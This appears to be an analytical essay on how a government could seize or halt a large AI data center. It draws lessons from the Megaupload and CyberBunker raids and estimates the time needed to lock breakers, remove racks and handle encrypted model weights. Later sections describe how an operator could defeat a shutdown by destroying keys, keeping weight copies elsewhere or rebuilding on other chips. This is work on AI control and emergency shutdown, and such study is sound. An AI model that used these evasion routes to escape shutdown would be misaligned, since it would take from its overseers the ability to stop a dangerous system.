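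The judge told the parties to negotiate, but they failed to agree. By August 2015, QTS had bought Carpathia and inherited the servers. QTS's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Renewed Motion for Protective Order* (2015) puts the cost of storage at $5,760 a month, about 2 percent of the original rate, and says that nobody had used the servers in litigation since March 2012. TorrentFreak's *US Govt. Denies Responsibility for Megaupload’s Servers* reported in September 2015 that the government had also rejected a proposal to buy the servers.

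An operator or landlord would fight much harder over a large AI site. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, leaving 100,000 chips idle would mean $7.2 million a day in lost rental income, 800 times what Carpathia was paying. The operator would go to court within hours. A government that wants to hold such a site for more than a few days needs to settle beforehand who will pay for guards, maintenance and the owner's losses. Otherwise it may be pressed to give up control before it has dealt with the danger, or the company left with the bill may dispose of the evidence.

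### Data that did not survive the wait

In the Netherlands, Leaseweb wiped Megaupload's data. Leaseweb says that it stored the 630 servers for over a year, without being paid or asked to, and told Megaupload that it planned to reuse them. When it got no answer, it began wiping them in February 2013. Megaupload's founder, Kim Dotcom, said that his lawyers had repeatedly asked Leaseweb to keep the data, according to The Independent's *Kim Dotcom's files are wiped in 'largest data massacre in history'*. Leaseweb's *Second statement on former client MegaUpload* acknowledges an email that Megaupload's lawyers had cited as such a request. Whoever is right, Leaseweb's commercial decision made the seizure irreversible for the data on those servers.

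Data can also be lost more slowly, through storage alone. TorrentFreak's *Megaupload Hard Drives Are Unreadable, Hosting Company Warns* reported in 2016 that Cogent could no longer read 8 of its 16 backup drives, and that its original machines were no longer intact. Cogent thought the moving parts that read the disks might have stuck.

A draft of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2017) sets out a careful process for recovering data from the drives. Cogent would ship them in locked containers to a recovery company, which would work on a computer with no internet connection and send back two copies by separate couriers. The film and music companies suing Megaupload would pay. According to TorrentFreak (2017), the final order allowed the recovery but barred everyone from reading the recovered data without the court's permission.

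AI servers mostly use flash drives, which have no moving parts to stick but slowly lose the electric charge that stores their data. The industry standard for data-center flash drives requires a drive at the end of its rated life to hold its data for only three months without power at 40°C. Newer drives, or drives kept cooler, hold data much longer. Officials who want to preserve seized weights should still copy them soon. This is easy because a one-terabyte model is tiny compared with Megaupload's files.

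Seized hardware also loses value. AI chips stored for five years would be several generations old when returned, so for the owner a long seizure is close to confiscation. Legal disputes can easily last that long. Reuters' *Megaupload founder Kim Dotcom loses latest appeal against extradition to US* reported on July 1, 2026, more than 14 years after the raid, that Dotcom was still in New Zealand and had one more court to appeal to.

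### Customers who had nothing to do with the case

Carpathia's servers held data from up to 66 million users. One of them, Kyle Goodwin, filmed high school sports in Ohio and kept copies of his videos on Megaupload and on a hard drive at home. The drive failed in the same month as the raid, and when he tried to download the Megaupload copies, he could not get past the welcome screen. Goodwin (2017) told an appeals court in *Petition for Writ of Mandamus on Behalf of Kyle Goodwin* that he had been asking for his files for five years and the lower court had still not ruled on his request.

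By then the servers were switched off in a climate-controlled warehouse. The petition cites QTS's November 2015 warning to the court of a "high likelihood" that many of the drives would fail. The appeals court turned Goodwin down, according to TorrentFreak's *Appeals Court Won’t Help Megaupload User to Get His Files Back*. The government had told him in 2012 that Megaupload's terms warned users not to keep their only copy there. Goodwin had kept his own copy until his drive broke. *Brief of Interested Party Kyle Goodwin in Support of Emergency Motion* criticizes the government for making "no attempt to prevent or even mitigate the collateral damage".

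Removing shared hardware can hurt bystanders even faster. In April 2009, FBI agents investigating alleged fraud against telephone companies took equipment from Core IP Networks, a hosting company in Dallas. Its chief executive, Matthew Simpson, said about 50 businesses had lost access to their email and data. One of them, Liquid Motors, managed inventory for car dealers. It asked a federal court to order the FBI to return its servers, but the court refused.

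The agents in Ashburn avoided some of this by copying data on site, but Megaupload's customers still lost everything they had stored there because the whole service went down. At a shared AI data center, officials could spare other tenants by seizing only the racks that the developer rents. They would need the landlord's records to identify those racks, and a separate breaker for each group of racks.

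### CyberBunker, September 2019

CyberBunker's operators designed it to resist seizure. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (2023), describes a 13-hectare former military site in western Germany with five underground floors and more than 300 rooms. A Dutch foundation run by the main defendant bought it in 2013. The business promised customers that it would keep them online "no matter what" and protect their servers from bombs, floods and governments. It registered most of its internet addresses to a Dutch shell company and implied on its website that the machines were in the Netherlands, so police who traced an address would look in the wrong country.

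German police investigated CyberBunker for five years, according to Slashdot's *The Cold War Bunker That Became Home To a Dark-Web Empire*, which summarizes a New Yorker article. On September 26, 2019, they raided the bunker with more than 600 people, including the federal police's elite GSG 9 unit. DW's *Darknet cybercrime servers hosted in NATO bunker* (2019) says they had to get past a fence, surveillance cameras and iron doors, and quotes an official saying they also cracked digital protections. Protothema's *Drug & fraud gang ran cyber-crime HQ in a Cold War bunker* reports that 650 officers took part and that police seized 200 servers.

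Police might have taken the bunker offline with far less effort through a single order to the outside internet provider it depended on. The BGH found that in the few cases where the operators switched off a customer's server, they did so to stop that provider from blocking their addresses or the whole bunker. But an order to the provider would have warned the operators, who could have destroyed evidence or moved the servers. Police wanted arrests and data as well as a shutdown, which required surprise and a large force. Krebs on Security (2019) reported seven arrests.

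The trial court in Trier convicted eight people in December 2021 and gave them sentences from one year, suspended, to five years and nine months. It calculated that about 84 percent of CyberBunker's customers used their servers for crime. The rest may have lost their service without doing anything illegal.

The trial court refused to confiscate the equipment on the prosecutors' list because it found that the list did not identify individual items precisely enough. In September 2023 the BGH upheld the convictions but overturned that refusal. It ruled that the trial court should have worked out the details itself, and sent the question back for a new hearing. Four years after the raid, the courts had still not settled who would get the equipment. Officials who seize an AI site would have to list tens of thousands of nearly identical parts, so they should copy the operator's inventory, with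 its serial numbers, on the first day.

The operators' history also shows why seizing hardware alone may not be enough. They had run an earlier CyberBunker in the Netherlands, where firefighters discovered an ecstasy lab after a fire. The main defendant then moved the business to a bunker in Germany, where the group at first managed its Dutch servers remotely and gradually moved them over. According to Krebs on Security, at least two of the accused had already lost one bunker-based hosting business to a police raid. People with money, skills and customers can replace seized servers, and an AI developer with a copy of its weights could do the same if it could find enough chips.

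### Moving 100,000 AI chips

Seizing a commercial AI campus would probably not require 650 armed officers, because its address is public and its staff are unlikely to resist by force. But removing the hardware would be much harder than at CyberBunker. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a widely used rack-sized AI system, contains 72 chips, weighs about 1.36 metric tons and draws about 120 kilowatts. A site with 100,000 chips would need the following.

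| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 100,000 ÷ 72 | 1,389 |
| Weight | 1,389 × 1.36 metric tons | About 1,890 metric tons |
| Power | 1,389 × 120 kW | About 167 MW |
| Truckloads | 14 racks (19 metric tons) per truck | About 100 |

These figures leave out the storage, network switches and cooling equipment. At an assumed $3 million per rack, the load would be worth more than $4 billion, and the government might have to pay for anything it broke.

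Few companies publish how fast they install AI racks. One of the fastest known cases is Colossus, which xAI built in Memphis in 2024 with 100,000 NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA said 19 days passed between the arrival of the first rack and the start of training. If all the chips were installed in that time, removing them at the same pace would take another 19 days. But training can start before the last rack is in place, so the real installation rate may have been lower.

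Removal involves fewer steps than installation because nobody has to test the machines. But crews would have to drain the liquid cooling, disconnect thousands of cables and record each item as evidence. They would also need loading docks, lifting equipment and a secure warehouse. Two to three weeks seems realistic for an experienced crew working around the clock. Police without such a crew could take months. Putting everything back would take at least as long, plus time for testing and repairs. Cryptocurrency miners could move their machines far more easily.

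### Locking the site instead

To stop the computing, officials only have to keep the operator from switching the machines on. The quickest way is to occupy the building, turn off the power and lock the switches. The 167-megawatt site would have about 67 of the Argonne template's power blocks. If an engineer needs five minutes to open and padlock the breakers downstream of the UPS in each block, four engineers could finish in about an hour and a half.

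| Method | Estimated time | To undo it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupy the site and padlock the breakers | An hour or two after entry | Remove the locks, then restart over hours or days | Needs guards for as long as it lasts |
| Remove one large breaker from each power block | About half a day | Reinstall the breakers, then restart | Operator may have spares |
| Remove the switches that connect the racks | A day or more | Reinstall, reconnect and test | Each rack can still run a model by itself |
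| Remove all the racks | Two to three weeks or more | At least as long | Slow and expensive, with a risk of damage |

Padlocks are enough while guards are present. For a longer halt with fewer guards, the government could take parts the site can't run without. Many large breakers slide out of their cabinets on rails for maintenance. If two technicians with a lift could remove one in 15 minutes, four pairs could remove 67 in a little over four hours, and the breakers would fit on a truck or two. Replacements this large can take months to arrive. Officials would also have to collect the spares and check that nobody could power the racks from another panel.

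Seizing the network switches between racks would stop a large training run, but a finished model could keep running because each of the 1,389 racks has enough memory to run its own copies of a trillion-parameter model.

A mix of methods would suit most cases. Officials could lock the whole site on the first day, remove breakers if the dispute continues, and move the racks later or not at all. This sequence reduces the disruption from a false alarm, since a site that has only been locked for a day can restart as quickly as one that has had a blackout.

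### What happens to the weights

Once the power goes off, only the copies on the drives remain, and whether anyone can read them depends on encryption. Many data-center drives encrypt everything they store and lock when they lose power. The server must then supply a key to unlock them.

If a security chip in the server holds the decryption key, officials who take the whole server may still be able to start it and read the drives, but they won't be able to read a drive taken without the server. If the key comes from another site, the developer can withhold or delete it. A landlord usually can't help officials read the data. Carpathia owned Megaupload's servers and kept them in its building, but it couldn't log in and said it could only delete the data.

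A running server has access to the decryption keys and the unlocked files, so investigators who want to read the drives have a reason to leave the machines on. They would cut the network, move staff away from their keyboards, copy the keys and the most important files, and only then turn off the power. This might take hours, during which the model could keep running inside the building. Officials who consider the model dangerous should cut the power first and accept that they may never be able to read the seized drives.

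An operator with a few seconds' warning can also destroy its encryption keys, which makes every drive that depends on them permanently unreadable. This does little harm if the government only wants the site to stop, but it erases the evidence of what the model was doing. The government also can't tell from this whether other copies or a backup of the keys exist.

If a government holds encrypted drives in a guarded building, no one can run the model stored on them, even if officials can't read the weights. But if officials return the machines to a developer that still has the keys, the developer can load the model again within minutes. Without the keys, officials also can't check which model the drives contain or confirm that the developer has removed it.

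Seizure has no effect on copies at other sites. The Megaupload raid took down the whole service because authorities in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and New Zealand acted on the same day, and nobody could have moved its 25 million gigabytes of data overnight. Model weights are small enough to copy in minutes, and most developers will have copies elsewhere long before any raid.
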